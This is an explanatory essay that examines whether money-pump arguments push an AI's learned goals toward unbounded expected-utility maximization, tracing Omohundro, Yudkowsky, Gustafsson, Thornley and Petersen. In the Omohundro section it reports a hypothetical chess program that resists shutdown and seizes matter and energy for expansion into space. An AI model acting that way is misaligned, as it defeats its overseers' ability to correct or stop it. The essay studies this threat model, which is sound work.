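# Do money-pump arguments push an AI's learned goals toward unbounded utility maximization?

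## The argument from exploitation to unbounded maximization

In decision theory, the study of how agents choose given what they believe and want, a money pump is a series of choices, known in advance, that leaves an agent with something it likes less than what it could have kept for free. The simplest example involves an agent whose preferences run in a circle. Take a driver who prefers being in San Francisco to being in Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. As Omohundro pointed out in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), this driver will spend time and energy going around the loop and end up back at the start. A money-pump argument uses cases like this to conclude that an agent should not have certain preferences.

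Some writers on AI use the argument to predict how AI systems will develop. Training leaves a system with learned goals, meaning whatever it has come to pursue or favour, whether or not its designers intended it. These writers argue that if those goals are inconsistent enough for others to exploit, a capable system will end up with more consistent ones, and that consistent goals make it an expected-utility maximizer, an agent whose choices can be described as picking the option with the highest probability-weighted average of some score. Some also expect the system to increase that score without limit, using whatever matter and energy it can reach, on Earth and then beyond. If all of this follows, even a system with a harmless-looking goal is dangerous, and the danger comes from the logic of choice rather than from a mistake in picking the goal.

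### Preferences, prospects and expected utility

In this literature, an agent prefers A to B if it would choose A when offered both. The options are prospects, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. A sure outcome is the simplest case.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates expected utility with the decision whether to carry an umbrella, which has three possible outcomes: dry without an umbrella, dry with one, and wet. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how desirable the agent finds it. Suppose the numbers are 10, 8 and 0, and the chance of rain is 80%. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2, while taking it gives 8 whatever the weather, so the agent takes it. If the chance of rain were below 20%, leaving it would have the higher expected utility, and the agent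 would go without.

The general formula is

EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) × U(a, s)

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world s (rain, no rain), Cr(s) is the agent's degree of belief in each, and U(a, s) is the utility of what happens if the agent does a and the state is s.

Utility is different from money and pleasure. A bet that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails has an expected monetary value of £3, but someone who needs their last £4 for the bus home can sensibly turn it down, because losing £4 would hurt them more than winning £10 would help. The scale is also arbitrary, so doubling every number in the umbrella case, or adding a million to each, would leave every choice the same. The relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers are meaningful, though. In the umbrella case, the nuisance of carrying an umbrella is a quarter as bad as getting wet when you could have been dry under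 one.

Why should anyone's choices fit this pattern? In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, proved that they do whenever the agent's preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two prospects, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B by the agent's lights, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
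- Independence: mixing the same third thing into both options does not flip a preference. If you prefer tea to coffee, you also prefer a coin flip between tea and water to a coin flip between coffee and water.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some chance of A is high enough that the agent would give up a sure B to gamble on A at the risk of C, and some chance is low enough that it would rather keep B.

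The theorem shows that, for a fixed set of outcomes, an agent chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function if and only if its preferences satisfy all four axioms. Writers on AI call such an agent coherent.

### The argument in five steps

Put in order, the forecast looks like this:

1. Training leaves an AI system with untidy learned goals. Its preferences may run in circles, leave some options unranked or shift with the situation.
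2. An agent whose preferences break any of the four axioms is exploitable: some series of trades would leave it worse off by its own lights.
3. Sufficiently capable agents do not stay exploitable.
4. So a sufficiently capable AI system will satisfy the axioms, and will act as an expected-utility maximizer.
5. An expected-utility maximizer can nearly always do better with more resources. So the system will pursue something without limit, and in the end expand across as much of the cosmos as it can reach.

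This argument is a composite. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, states its middle part carefully, taking steps 2 and 3 as separate premises and using the theorem to derive step 4 from them. Bales adds a further premise, that knowing an AI system will act as an expected-utility maximizer helps us predict what it will do. Without something like this premise, step 4 could be true but of no practical interest. Other writers aim at a looser conclusion than step 4. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes a line of thought on which coherence makes advanced AI "goal-directed", meaning that it consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

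The steps call for different kinds of evidence. Step 2 depends on how money pumps work, which axioms they support, and whether two kinds of agent can avoid them. Agents with incomplete preferences leave some pairs of options unranked, and agents with context-dependent preferences rank the same options differently in different situations. Step 3 depends on how much pressure exploitation puts on a goal that training has produced. Tests of current AI systems bear on step 1 and on whether anything like the move to step 4 is already happening. Step 5 raises the questions of whether coherence determines how much an agent wants and over what region, and whether an unbounded utility function can handle infinite gambles. The expansion that step 5 predicts might happen some other way even if the first four steps fail.

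### Omohundro: vulnerabilities in place of axioms

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company Self-Aware Systems was working on self-improving AI, presented the argument at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in September 2007. The founders of decision theory had derived the maximizing agent from axioms. Omohundro thought this was a weak basis for predictions about machines, because it is hard to argue that a system that evolved in some complicated way will obey any particular list of axioms. He said the argument is much stronger if disobeying the axioms wastes the system's resources. He therefore recast the axioms as the absence of "vulnerabilities", meaning anything in the agent's make-up that uses up resources (space, time, matter or usable energy) with no benefit from the agent's own point of view. He claimed that an agent with no vulnerabilities must behave like the rational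 agent of the economics textbooks (step 2).

For step 3, Omohundro relied on self-improvement. He described a male bird that mistook its reflection in the bumper of his family's car for a rival and flew at it for hours, returning every day for a month. Natural selection produces rational behaviour only in situations that actually come up, and the bird's ancestors had not lived among shiny bumpers. A self-improving system, Omohundro argued, can look ahead and remove weaknesses before they have caused it harm. The argument needs this foresight because competitors can exploit only the weaknesses they have found. It therefore depends more heavily on systems that inspect and rewrite their own preferences. Bales doubts that we should expect this, and instead attributes the pressure to developers' work, the selection of more capable systems over less capable ones, and the use of AI to build better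 AI.

Step 5 is also Omohundro's. He said a rational economic agent can be thought of as a device "for converting resources into expected utility". For almost any goal, more resources allow more utility. He derived four "drives" from this, towards efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. His main example was a chess program whose utility function is the total number of games it wins. It resists being switched off because it would then win no more games. Extra matter and energy would let it win more, and most of the matter and energy is in space, so it starts building a spaceship. According to the abstract of the technical paper behind the talk, the acquisition drive promotes "rapid physical expansion and imperialism".

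Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in a conference volume in 2008, brought the argument to AI researchers. His restatement, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), reused the chess robot example.

Omohundro hedged his argument more than the spaceship example suggests. By "drive" he meant a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it, and the abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* says that systems will strive to "approximate" rational economic behaviour. In the 2007 talk he allowed that designers could give a system goals with built-in limits on resource use, though he thought the pressure to acquire more would remain. He also said that space is especially attractive to a system that plans very far ahead. In a talk the next March, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he said that a self-improving AI would have an incentive to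 remove all its irrationalities if doing so did not take too many resources. The fully rational agent is the limit of that process, which a system may approach but never reach.

### Yudkowsky: coherent as far as anyone can tell

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first people to write at length about the risks of advanced AI, developed the argument in two essays for Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. The earlier essay, *Optimized agent appears coherent* (2015), drops the assumption that the system rewrites itself and argues that any strong and general optimization is enough. Suppose a system spends $150 on taxi rides in a circle. The system or its programmers may notice the waste, or a reinforcement-learning process (which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward) may score the behaviour lower. None of these corrections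 requires knowledge of the axioms, only that a clear loss be treated as a problem. Such corrections, Yudkowsky argued, give even "an incoherent collection of shifting drives and desires" a path to coherence as more optimization goes into it, which links step 1 of the argument to step 4.

He concludes that an agent more capable than humans should look coherent to us. It will still have some inconsistencies, because perfect coherence takes more computation than any real agent has. But if humans can predict a particular inconsistency that hurts the agent, the agent can find it too, and will have removed it.

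The essay also describes ways the argument could fail. Some inconsistencies might do the agent no damage and so not be worth even a little computing power to fix. A training process might be strong enough to produce a very capable system yet fail to remove one particular kind of incoherence. People might build a powerful system by running known algorithms on enormous amounts of hardware and then prevent it from modifying itself. There might even be an undiscovered way of making decisions that is better than expected utility. Yudkowsky therefore advised that a plan for building AI safely should not assume coherence unless it has other safeguards. Later summaries of his position tend to leave this out.

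The second essay, Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), is the one people usually cite, and its best example shows what "acting as" a maximizer means. A hospital administrator named Robert has $100 million and cares only about saving as many lives as possible, not about money. If he succeeds, then (leaving aside options too big for his budget) an observer can find a price per life such that he took every option that cost less and rejected every option that cost more. If no such price exists, he could have saved more people by spending the same money differently. Yet Robert may never have thought of a price, and may find the idea repugnant. If the most he paid was $500,000 per life and the cheapest option he rejected cost $600,000 per life, any price between the two fits his choices equally well.

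So the claim in step 4 does not require a machine to contain a utility function or multiply anything by a probability. Bales makes the same distinction and works with the weaker "as if" reading, because it is enough for predicting behaviour. Omohundro went further and expected self-improving systems to write their goals as explicit utility functions, so that they could protect those goals from change.

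Yudkowsky limited the 2017 essay's claims in other ways too. Coherence does not determine what to value, or how much to value one thing relative to another; Robert would be just as coherent if he valued a child's life as much as five grandparents' lives. Yudkowsky described the essay's demonstrations as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, with the real proofs elsewhere. He offered expected utility as an "interim answer" to the question of what an advanced AI might look like from outside, by default and at least approximately. Neither essay argues for step 5.

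### Three meanings of "unbounded"

Step 5 has an ambiguity in it, because "without limit" can describe three different things.

- A utility function is unbounded when its values have no upper limit, so that for any number, however large, some possible outcome scores higher.
- A goal is insatiable when further resources keep their value for it and never run into steeply diminishing returns.
- A goal has unlimited scope when it is about the whole future, everywhere, rather than some particular place, period or task.

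Omohundro's chess machine is unbounded in all three ways. Each win adds a point, with no limit on the total, more hardware always lets it play more games, and a game counts the same wherever and whenever the machine plays it. Other goals have only one or two of these features.

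## How money pumps work and which axioms they support

Step 2 of the argument is that an agent whose preferences violate any of the four axioms can be exploited. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson makes the fullest case for this in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), where he takes the axioms one at a time and tries to build a money pump against every way of violating them. He thinks this works for completeness, transitivity and independence, but for continuity he has only "almost a money-pump argument".

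### Preferences in a circle

In Gustafsson's first example, set in 1955, a dean has offered a candidate a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). The other two contracts are an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank lowers the salary only a little. But he prefers C to A, because C pays much more. The dean hints that C might become available, and the candidate pays him $20 to swap A for C. He then pays another $20 to swap C for B, and a third $20 to swap B for A. He now holds the contract he started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the trades.

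For the bribes to work, Gustafsson assumes that anyone who prefers X to Y prefers it by some margin, and so would give up at least a tiny amount of something they care about to get X instead of Y. Without this assumption, the candidate could avoid the money pump by refusing to give anything up.

The candidate treats each offer as if it were the last. He also knows less than the dean, who has planned all three swaps, and losing money to someone better informed doesn't show that anything is wrong with your preferences. So a convincing pump has to work on a candidate who knows every offer in advance. This one doesn't, because he can use backward induction, which means working out what he would do at the last decision and then reasoning back to the first. To keep the sums simple, suppose only the last swap costs $20.

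- Third offer, B for A at a cost of $20: he would accept, since he prefers A to B even with $20 missing.
- Second offer, C for B: accepting would take him to the third offer, and so to A minus $20. He prefers C to A, and therefore to A minus $20, so he would refuse.
- First offer, A for C: accepting means ending up with C. He prefers C to A, so he accepts.

He finishes with C and has paid nothing. His preferences still run in a circle, but looking ahead has protected him.

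In 2000 the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz published a pump that works on a candidate who reasons this way. The exploiter repeats any offer the candidate refuses, up to a total of three offers. Working backwards, the candidate now takes all three swaps and pays for A. But this reasoning requires him to predict that he would go back to choosing rationally after making an irrational choice. Having made such a choice would give him some reason to doubt that, and once he doubts it, the calculation no longer works.

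### The Upfront Money Pump

*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) avoids this problem by reversing the order of the offers and making every acceptance final. The candidate holds A. The dean tells him about three offers, which he will make in order until the candidate accepts one.

| Offer | If he accepts, he gets | If he refuses, he ends up with | His choice |
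|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A minus $20 | B | Accept |
| 2 | B | C | Accept |
| 3 | C | A | Accept |

The table is easiest to follow from the bottom up. At the third offer, the candidate would swap A for C. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave him with C, and he prefers B to C, so he would take B. Refusing the first offer would therefore leave him with B, and he prefers A minus $20 to B. So he pays the dean $20 for the contract he already had, which he could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

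This version assumes much less about the candidate's future rationality, because it doesn't depend on what he would do after an irrational choice. Suppose that refusing the first offer were rational. Then he would reach the second offer without having made a mistake, and with no reason to distrust himself. If refusing were rational there too, he would reach the third offer, still without having made a mistake, and take C. But he could have foreseen this, and he prefers B to C, so refusing the second offer would be irrational after all. He would therefore take B at the second offer. Since he prefers A minus $20 to B, refusing the first offer would be irrational as well.

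The exploiter can make the loss as large as he likes, provided that each preference in the cycle holds even when the preferred option costs one cent more. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a long series of offers that starts with A for $1,000,000.02, then B for a cent less, then C for a cent less than B, and repeats this cycle at falling prices until it reaches C for one cent. The candidate prefers each offer to the next, and prefers C for one cent to A for free. Using backward induction, he accepts the first offer.

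Some philosophers reply that the candidate's first choice is sensible. He can't force his later self to refuse B and C, so keeping A for free was never an option. Gustafsson agrees that the choice is sensible given the candidate's preferences, but he objects to the preferences themselves because they are why the candidate can't count on himself to keep A.

The argument depends on the premise that only what the agent can still reach matters to a choice, which Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability. When the third offer comes, the candidate compares A with C as he would if they were the first contracts he had been offered, regardless of what he turned down earlier or had planned to do. A candidate who breaks this rule can decide at the start to refuse every offer, carry out the plan and keep A for free. Philosophers disagree about whether sticking to such a plan can be rational, and the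 disagreement matters most for agents with incomplete preferences.

In 2017, Arif Ahmed suggested another defence: an agent should avoid, where it can, any option that may lead to a result it would never pick from the full list of possible results. Nobody would pick A minus $20 from a list that also included A, so the candidate refuses the first offer. Gustafsson thinks the proof above already answers this defence, but he also built a pump for agents who follow Ahmed's rule. The candidate holds a ticket that will turn into A, B or C with equal chances. After the draw, the dean will offer to swap the contract he drew for one he prefers, for $40. He would accept whichever contract he drew, so he would still have an equal chance of ending up with each contract, but would be $40 poorer. He can prevent the later offer by paying $20 now. Ahmed's rule doesn't help him here, because both of the results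 he can expect are worse than keeping the ticket and paying nothing.

### From cycles to transitivity

Transitivity rules out more than cycles of strict preference. Consider a climber who prefers higher mountains but can only tell them apart when their heights differ enough. He is indifferent between Mont Blanc (4,810 m) and Monte Rosa (4,633 m), and between Monte Rosa and Gran Paradiso (4,061 m), but he prefers Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso. His preferences violate transitivity, but they contain no cycle of strict preference that a trader could exploit.

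The example comes from Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, a reply to an earlier paper in which Gustafsson had tried to extend the pump to cases like this. Gustafsson's idea was to turn the three options into three bets on the same three events:

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Mont Blanc | Monte Rosa | Gran Paradiso |
| Bet 2 | Monte Rosa | Gran Paradiso | Mont Blanc |
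| Bet 3 | Gran Paradiso | Mont Blanc | Monte Rosa |

Bet 2 is better than bet 1 if event 3 happens, and the climber is indifferent between them otherwise. If he always prefers a bet that is better in one case and no worse in the others, he prefers bet 2 to bet 1. By the same reasoning, he prefers bet 3 to bet 2 and bet 1 to bet 3. These strict preferences form a cycle, so the pump works on him.

Mongin accepted the logic but argued that it doesn't cover every case. The circle breaks if the climber thinks one of the events has no chance of happening. His tastes might also depend on the events. Suppose they concern his fitness next year. If it is excellent, all three climbs will bore him equally, and if it is poor, he will find them all equally horrible. He will care which mountain he gets only if his fitness is fair. He then has a strict preference in just one of the three columns, which isn't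 enough to make a circle.

Gustafsson's book keeps a version of the three bets and adds a second method. When the climber is indifferent between two options, the exploiter makes one of them slightly worse. If any such change makes the climber prefer the other option, the exploiter can turn indifference into strict preference one step at a time until the strict preferences form a circle. So the case for transitivity needs more assumptions than the case against such circles.

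### Independence

Suppose someone prefers $1 million for certain to a 50% chance of $3 million, because they don't want to risk getting nothing. But they also prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because they might get nothing either way and $3 million is the bigger prize. Gustafsson takes this example from a simplified version of a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, in which many people choose this way. These preferences violate independence because the second pair of options is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into both. That reduces the chance of $1 million from 100% to two in three, and the chance of $3 million from 50% to one in three.

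To pump this person, give them a ticket for a draw. With probability 2/3 the ticket turns into a coin flip for $3 million, and otherwise it is worthless. Overall it is a one-in-three chance of $3 million. Before the draw, they can pay $10 to keep the ticket and hear no more offers. If they refuse and the ticket survives the draw, they can swap the coin flip for a certain $1 million. They know all this from the start, so they have three possible plans:

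| Plan | Ticket survives (2/3) | Ticket is worthless (1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay at the start | Coin flip for $3 million, minus $10 | Nothing, minus $10 |
| Refuse, then swap | $1 million | Nothing |
| Refuse both offers | Coin flip for $3 million | Nothing |

If the ticket survived, they would take the certain million, so refusing to pay gives them a two-in-three chance of $1 million. They like that less than the ticket, and presumably still less than the ticket minus $10, so they pay. But if they had refused both offers, they would have had the same ticket and an extra $10, whatever the results of the draw and the coin toss.

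The money pump works against people who prefer A to B but reverse that preference when the same chance of a third outcome is mixed into both. Expected utility theory's independence axiom requires more than not reversing. The original preference must survive the mixing, so becoming indifferent also violates the axiom. To extend the pump to people who become indifferent, Gustafsson has to assume completeness, transitivity and the principle that making one possible outcome of a gamble worse makes the whole gamble worse.

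The newest pump of this family concerns ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones. In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) consider agents who would rather bet on an event with known odds than on one with unknown odds, and would also rather bet against the first than against the second. For example, if one urn holds half red and half black balls and another holds an unknown mix of the two colours, such an agent would rather bet on red from the first urn than on red from the second, and likewise for black.

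Now suppose the agent is about to learn whether the balls drawn from the two urns match. If they match, the two red tickets pay out in the same cases, so the agent no longer prefers one to the other. If they don't match, the mystery red ticket pays out exactly when the known black one does. If the agent then likes known black at least as much as known red, it again no longer prefers known red to mystery red. If it likes known red more, the same reasoning removes its preference for known black over mystery black. Either way, the agent can see in advance that one of its present preferences will disappear whatever it learns. If the ticket it favours in that pair already carries a one-cent fee, it will switch to the mystery ticket after hearing the news, to save the cent. At the start it doesn't want to switch, so it pays a second cent to avoid the news, even though it could have had the same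 ticket for one cent by listening and then not switching.

### Continuity: a penny for an ever smaller risk

A person might prefer two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, but refuse any risk of death, however small, for the second candy bar. These preferences violate continuity, the axiom under which some risk would be small enough to be worth taking.

Suppose this person has two candy bars but faces a small risk of death. They would rather have one candy bar and no risk, and they would rather have two candy bars minus a penny than one candy bar. So they would rather have two candy bars minus a penny than two candy bars with the risk, and will pay a penny to remove the risk. As Bales points out, they will pay the same penny whether the risk is 10%, 1%, 0.1%, or any smaller chance, however small. In the mirror-image case, an agent pays a fixed sum for a vanishingly small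 chance of some wonderful prize.

Bales calls this quasi-exploitation, because the agent isn't guaranteed to lose. Even at one chance in a trillion, the penny buys something the agent wants. To count such payments as irrational, Gustafsson needs a new premise, that it is irrational to pay a fixed amount for something arbitrarily likely to turn out the same as what you could have had for free. He allows that this premise may be less plausible than the ban on ordinary exploitation, and that an agent who thinks one outcome infinitely worse than another may have a good reason to make such payments.

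Gustafsson describes an agent that compares prospects by the chance of the worst outcome, looks at the next worst only if those chances are equal, and works its way up. Its preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, and no series of trades, however clever, can force a sure loss on it. In the forum post *Is there a coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a reader of Yudkowsky's 2017 essay asked about a similar agent, which compares options on one value first and uses a second only to break ties. The essay's arguments don't seem to rule out such an agent.

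So an unexploitable AI could give one value absolute priority over everything else. Bales's example is a system designed to promote wellbeing that treats the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. It would accept some fixed loss to avoid any chance of such suffering. Even so, a con artist who promised to prevent infinite suffering for £100 would probably fail, because the system would look for the best way to prevent it, and there are likely to be better ways than giving £100 to a probable liar.

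Agents like this aren't expected-utility maximizers, because no single scale of numbers captures their preferences. But they aren't necessarily less extreme. Almost anything an agent does could slightly change its chance of achieving its top priority, so in practice that priority might determine nearly every decision, and the agent might use all its resources on tiny improvements to that chance.

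Some arguments for continuity don't involve money pumps. In *Continuity and catastrophic risk*, Stefánsson (2021) considers someone who, when no risk is involved, always prefers more of something that can vary smoothly, such as lifetime income. He argues that this person can't rationally accept continuity in easy cases but reject it when catastrophe is possible. His argument applies to agents with one smooth scale of value, but not to those that give one kind of value priority over another even when nothing is uncertain. Bales suggests that forecasters could instead keep continuity as a simplifying assumption or use formal models without it, though those models may support fewer predictions about what an AI would do.

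### What depends on completeness

Gustafsson says the order of his arguments matters. The argument for completeness doesn't use the other axioms. The argument for transitivity assumes completeness, the one for independence assumes both, and the one for continuity assumes all three. If the pump against incomplete preferences fails, as its critics say it does, then so does his case for the other axioms in the form that expected utility theory needs.

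Two of his results would still hold, because they don't use completeness. One rules out circles of preference, including those in which some steps are indifference. The other rules out the outright reversals shown in the lottery ticket example. An agent that leaves some options unranked would still have reason to avoid both, but avoiding them isn't enough to make it an expected-utility maximizer.

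Gustafsson also limits his version of the theory to prospects with finitely many possible outcomes. Extending it to prospects with infinitely many outcomes requires a principle beyond the four axioms, and such prospects are hard to ignore when goals have no upper limit.

### Theorems, arguments and predictions

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes the four axioms and gives no reason why anyone's preferences should satisfy them. It does not involve trades or losses. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), which gives computer-checkable proofs of the theorem, also assumes the axioms and uses money pumps only as an informal reason to accept transitivity.

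Writers on AI have often claimed more than this, saying that "coherence theorems" prove an agent will be liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it acts as an expected-utility maximizer. A dominated strategy is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about, and better in none. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) went through the theorems these writers cite and concluded that none of them proves this claim.

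- Savage's theorem works out an agent's probabilities from its preferences, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's takes the probabilities as given. But it too starts from axioms and says nothing about dominated strategies.
- Dutch-book arguments do show that certain agents will accept bets that add up to a sure loss. They concern the agent's degrees of belief, though, and put no constraint on its preferences.
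- The complete class theorem comes closest. It says that no alternative dominates a policy if and only if the policy maximizes expected utility for some set of probabilities, none of them zero. But it assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start.

Thornley finds a similar gap in Omohundro's attempt to show that an agent without vulnerabilities must maximize utility. He thinks Omohundro overlooked both continuity and completeness, and that overlooking completeness led him to treat ruling out circular preferences as if it established transitivity.

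Gustafsson's arguments are more careful, but someone could still reject their premises. Besides Decision-Tree Separability and the claim that every preference comes with a margin, he assumes that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what you could keep for free. He also assumes that if your preferences would force you to be irrational in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. He thinks your rationality shouldn't depend on whether you happen to meet the dean. Even Elga and Gustafsson say in a footnote that the step from exploitable to irrational needs more support. Someone would have to show that agents with orthodox preferences are safe from pumps, and answer the many objections to this kind of inference.

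These premises are meant to show that rationality requires agents to satisfy the axioms, whereas the forecast about AI needs the conclusion that sufficiently advanced systems will satisfy them. Gustafsson says he isn't trying to show that avoiding circular preferences is useful, or that anyone is likely to run into a pump. When experiments found that people don't let exploiters pump them over and over, he saw no problem for his view, because he is defending an argument about rationality and not a way of making money. But usefulness and likelihood matter to a forecaster, because a pump that nobody operates gives a system no reason to change. Gustafsson also uses Decision-Tree Separability as a standard for judging choices, while the forecaster needs it as a prediction that a trained system will look only at what lies ahead of it, and training might produce a system that doesn't. Bales recognises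 this difference between the two projects, though he finds it plausible that the existing results for completeness, transitivity and independence carry over to AI.

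## Incomplete preferences and the attempt to pump them

Gustafsson's case for the other axioms depends on his money pump against agents with incomplete preferences. Writers on AI have disputed this pump at length, partly because some of them want to build systems with incomplete preferences.

### Telling a gap from indifference

Suppose a collector can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and she prefers neither to the other. She might be indifferent between them, or she might have a preferential gap, meaning a lack of preference that remains when one option is slightly improved. Thornley uses this example in *There are no coherence theorems* and distinguishes the two cases by adding a dollar to the egg. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. If the extra dollar doesn't make the collector prefer the egg, she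 has a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

A utility function can't represent a gap in her preferences. If the egg and the album had the same number, the egg plus a dollar would need that number too, because she also has no preference between it and the album. But she prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone, so its number would have to be higher. Having to choose doesn't show that her preferences are complete either. She may take the album because of a coin toss, and an observer couldn't tell from that whether adding a dollar to the egg would have changed her choice.

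This test gives the distinction practical importance. Gustafsson points out that merely relabelling all of an expected-utility maximizer's indifference as gaps would not make it any easier to exploit. In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) showed that improving one option is only one of three small changes that can reveal a gap, and identified the rationality conditions the test depends on. They also argue that the test needn't reveal any obstacle to choosing rationally.

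Gaps can arise when someone cares about two things and has no exact exchange rate between them. In one of Thornley's examples, a person choosing a career cares about love and money, and gives money a weight somewhere between 40% and 60%.

| Career | Love | Money | Score if money counts for 60% | Score if money counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 0 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Accountant with a raise | 0 | 11 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
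| Musician | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

She prefers one career to another only if it does at least as well on both weightings and better on at least one. She therefore prefers accountancy with the raise to accountancy without it, but she can't rank music against either.

Preferences like these have a problem that has nothing to do with trading. Suppose she could also become a teacher, which gets 4.9 points for love and 4.9 for money, and so scores 4.9 on either weighting. A coin toss between accountancy and music has an expected score of 5 on either weighting, so she prefers the toss to teaching. But she prefers neither accountancy nor music to teaching, so however the coin lands, she gets a career she doesn't prefer to the one she gave up. This breaks Negative Dominance, the rule that anyone who prefers one gamble to another should prefer some possible result of the first to some possible result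 of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that, over a rich enough set of options, incomplete preferences can't satisfy both this rule and independence. This is a real objection to incomplete preferences, but she hasn't been exploited, since she doesn't prefer teaching to the career she ends up with.

### From the egg to the album to a worse egg

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a pump for gaps in 1997. The collector starts with the egg. A trader offers her the album for it, and if she accepts, he then offers her the egg minus a dollar for the album. She doesn't prefer the egg to the album, so she may make the first trade. She doesn't prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar, so she may make the second. If she makes both, she has paid a dollar for an egg she could have kept, even though she knew about both offers from the start.

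The pump is non-forcing, because her preferences permit each losing step without requiring it. She can keep the egg or stop at the album without going against any of them. The candidate with circular preferences was worse off, since his preferences required him to pay the dean. Gustafsson agrees that a non-forcing pump is a poor way to make money, because the trader may end up having only swapped his album for her egg. So Gustafsson set out to build a forcing pump.

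Gustafsson begins by arguing that the collector should never have accepted the album. Making both trades is irrational, so at least one of the choices must have been irrational. He thinks it can't have been the later one, because by then she could no longer have the original egg and was choosing between two things she couldn't rank, so it must have been the earlier one. He adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what she does afterwards, so accepting the album was irrational even if she would have stopped there. This gives him a rule of precaution, which says that you shouldn't give something up for a choice that might leave you with a worse version of it, unless that choice might also leave you with something you prefer.

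In Chang's pump, a collector who follows this rule keeps her egg, but a trader can exploit her caution. He tells her about four offers, which he will make in order until she accepts one. If she refuses all four, she keeps the egg and pays nothing.

| Offer | If she accepts, she gets | If she refuses, she may end up with | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Egg minus $1 | Egg minus $2, or the album | Accept |
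| 2 | Egg minus $2 | The album | Either |
| 3 | The album | Album minus $1, or the egg | Accept |
| 4 | Album minus $1 | The egg | Either |

The reasoning again works backward from the last offer. At the fourth offer she can't rank the album minus a dollar against the egg, so she might accept or refuse. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave her with the album minus a dollar and couldn't leave her with anything she prefers to the album, so under the rule she accepts it. At the second offer she can't rank the egg minus $2 against the album, so again she might accept or refuse. Refusing the first offer could therefore cost her $2 instead of $1 and couldn't get her anything she prefers, so she pays the dollar.

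The pump assumes that the collector's gap is wide enough to remain after these small losses on both sides. Gustafsson defends this by arguing that if a comparison perplexes someone so much that a small loss on one side doesn't settle it, a small loss on the other side shouldn't either. The precaution rule is easier to doubt, because it has the collector pay to avoid later choices that she could handle well herself. If she could count on herself not to take a worse album after turning down a better one, she could refuse every offer and keep the egg.

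### Thornley's policy

Thornley proposed that an agent with gaps could follow a policy of this kind, never choosing an option it ranks strictly below one it has already turned down. In Chang's pump, a collector who has given up the egg for the album won't then take the egg minus a dollar. In the four-offer version, she won't pay $2 once she has refused to pay $1, and she won't take the album minus a dollar once she has refused the album. She ends up with the egg or the album and has paid nothing.

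He claims that this policy protects an agent against every money pump for completeness and never requires it to go against its preferences. His argument assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance what trades it will face, and that it can predict its later choices and take them into account. Suppose it turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The policy can cause trouble only if it forbids Y, because the agent prefers X to Y, and leaves it with Z, although it prefers Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, the agent also prefers X to Z, so everything it could get by turning down X was worse than X. An agent that could see this coming would have taken X, so it never faces the problem. The same reasoning covers longer series of choices. The assumptions about knowledge and foresight are fair in this debate, since Gustafsson's own pumps rely on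 them too.

### What Petersen proved

Petersen (2023) turned the idea into a set of theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Petersen wanted agents that avoid both forcing and non-forcing pumps, so that they never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. The theorems require only that no loop of preferences contains a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than transitivity.

An agent can avoid the pump by following a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point, the agent looks at the plans still open to it and rules out any that it strictly disprefers to another, along with any that it regards as exactly as good as one it has ruled out. From the remaining plans, it then excludes those that were already strictly worse than some alternative when it considered them earlier. It can pick any of the rest. When the collector holds the album and the trader offers the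 egg minus a dollar, her present preferences rule out neither option. But the egg minus a dollar was worse than the original egg from the beginning, so she keeps the album. The backward-looking step only narrows down the plans that her present preferences allow, so it never requires her to choose something she likes less.

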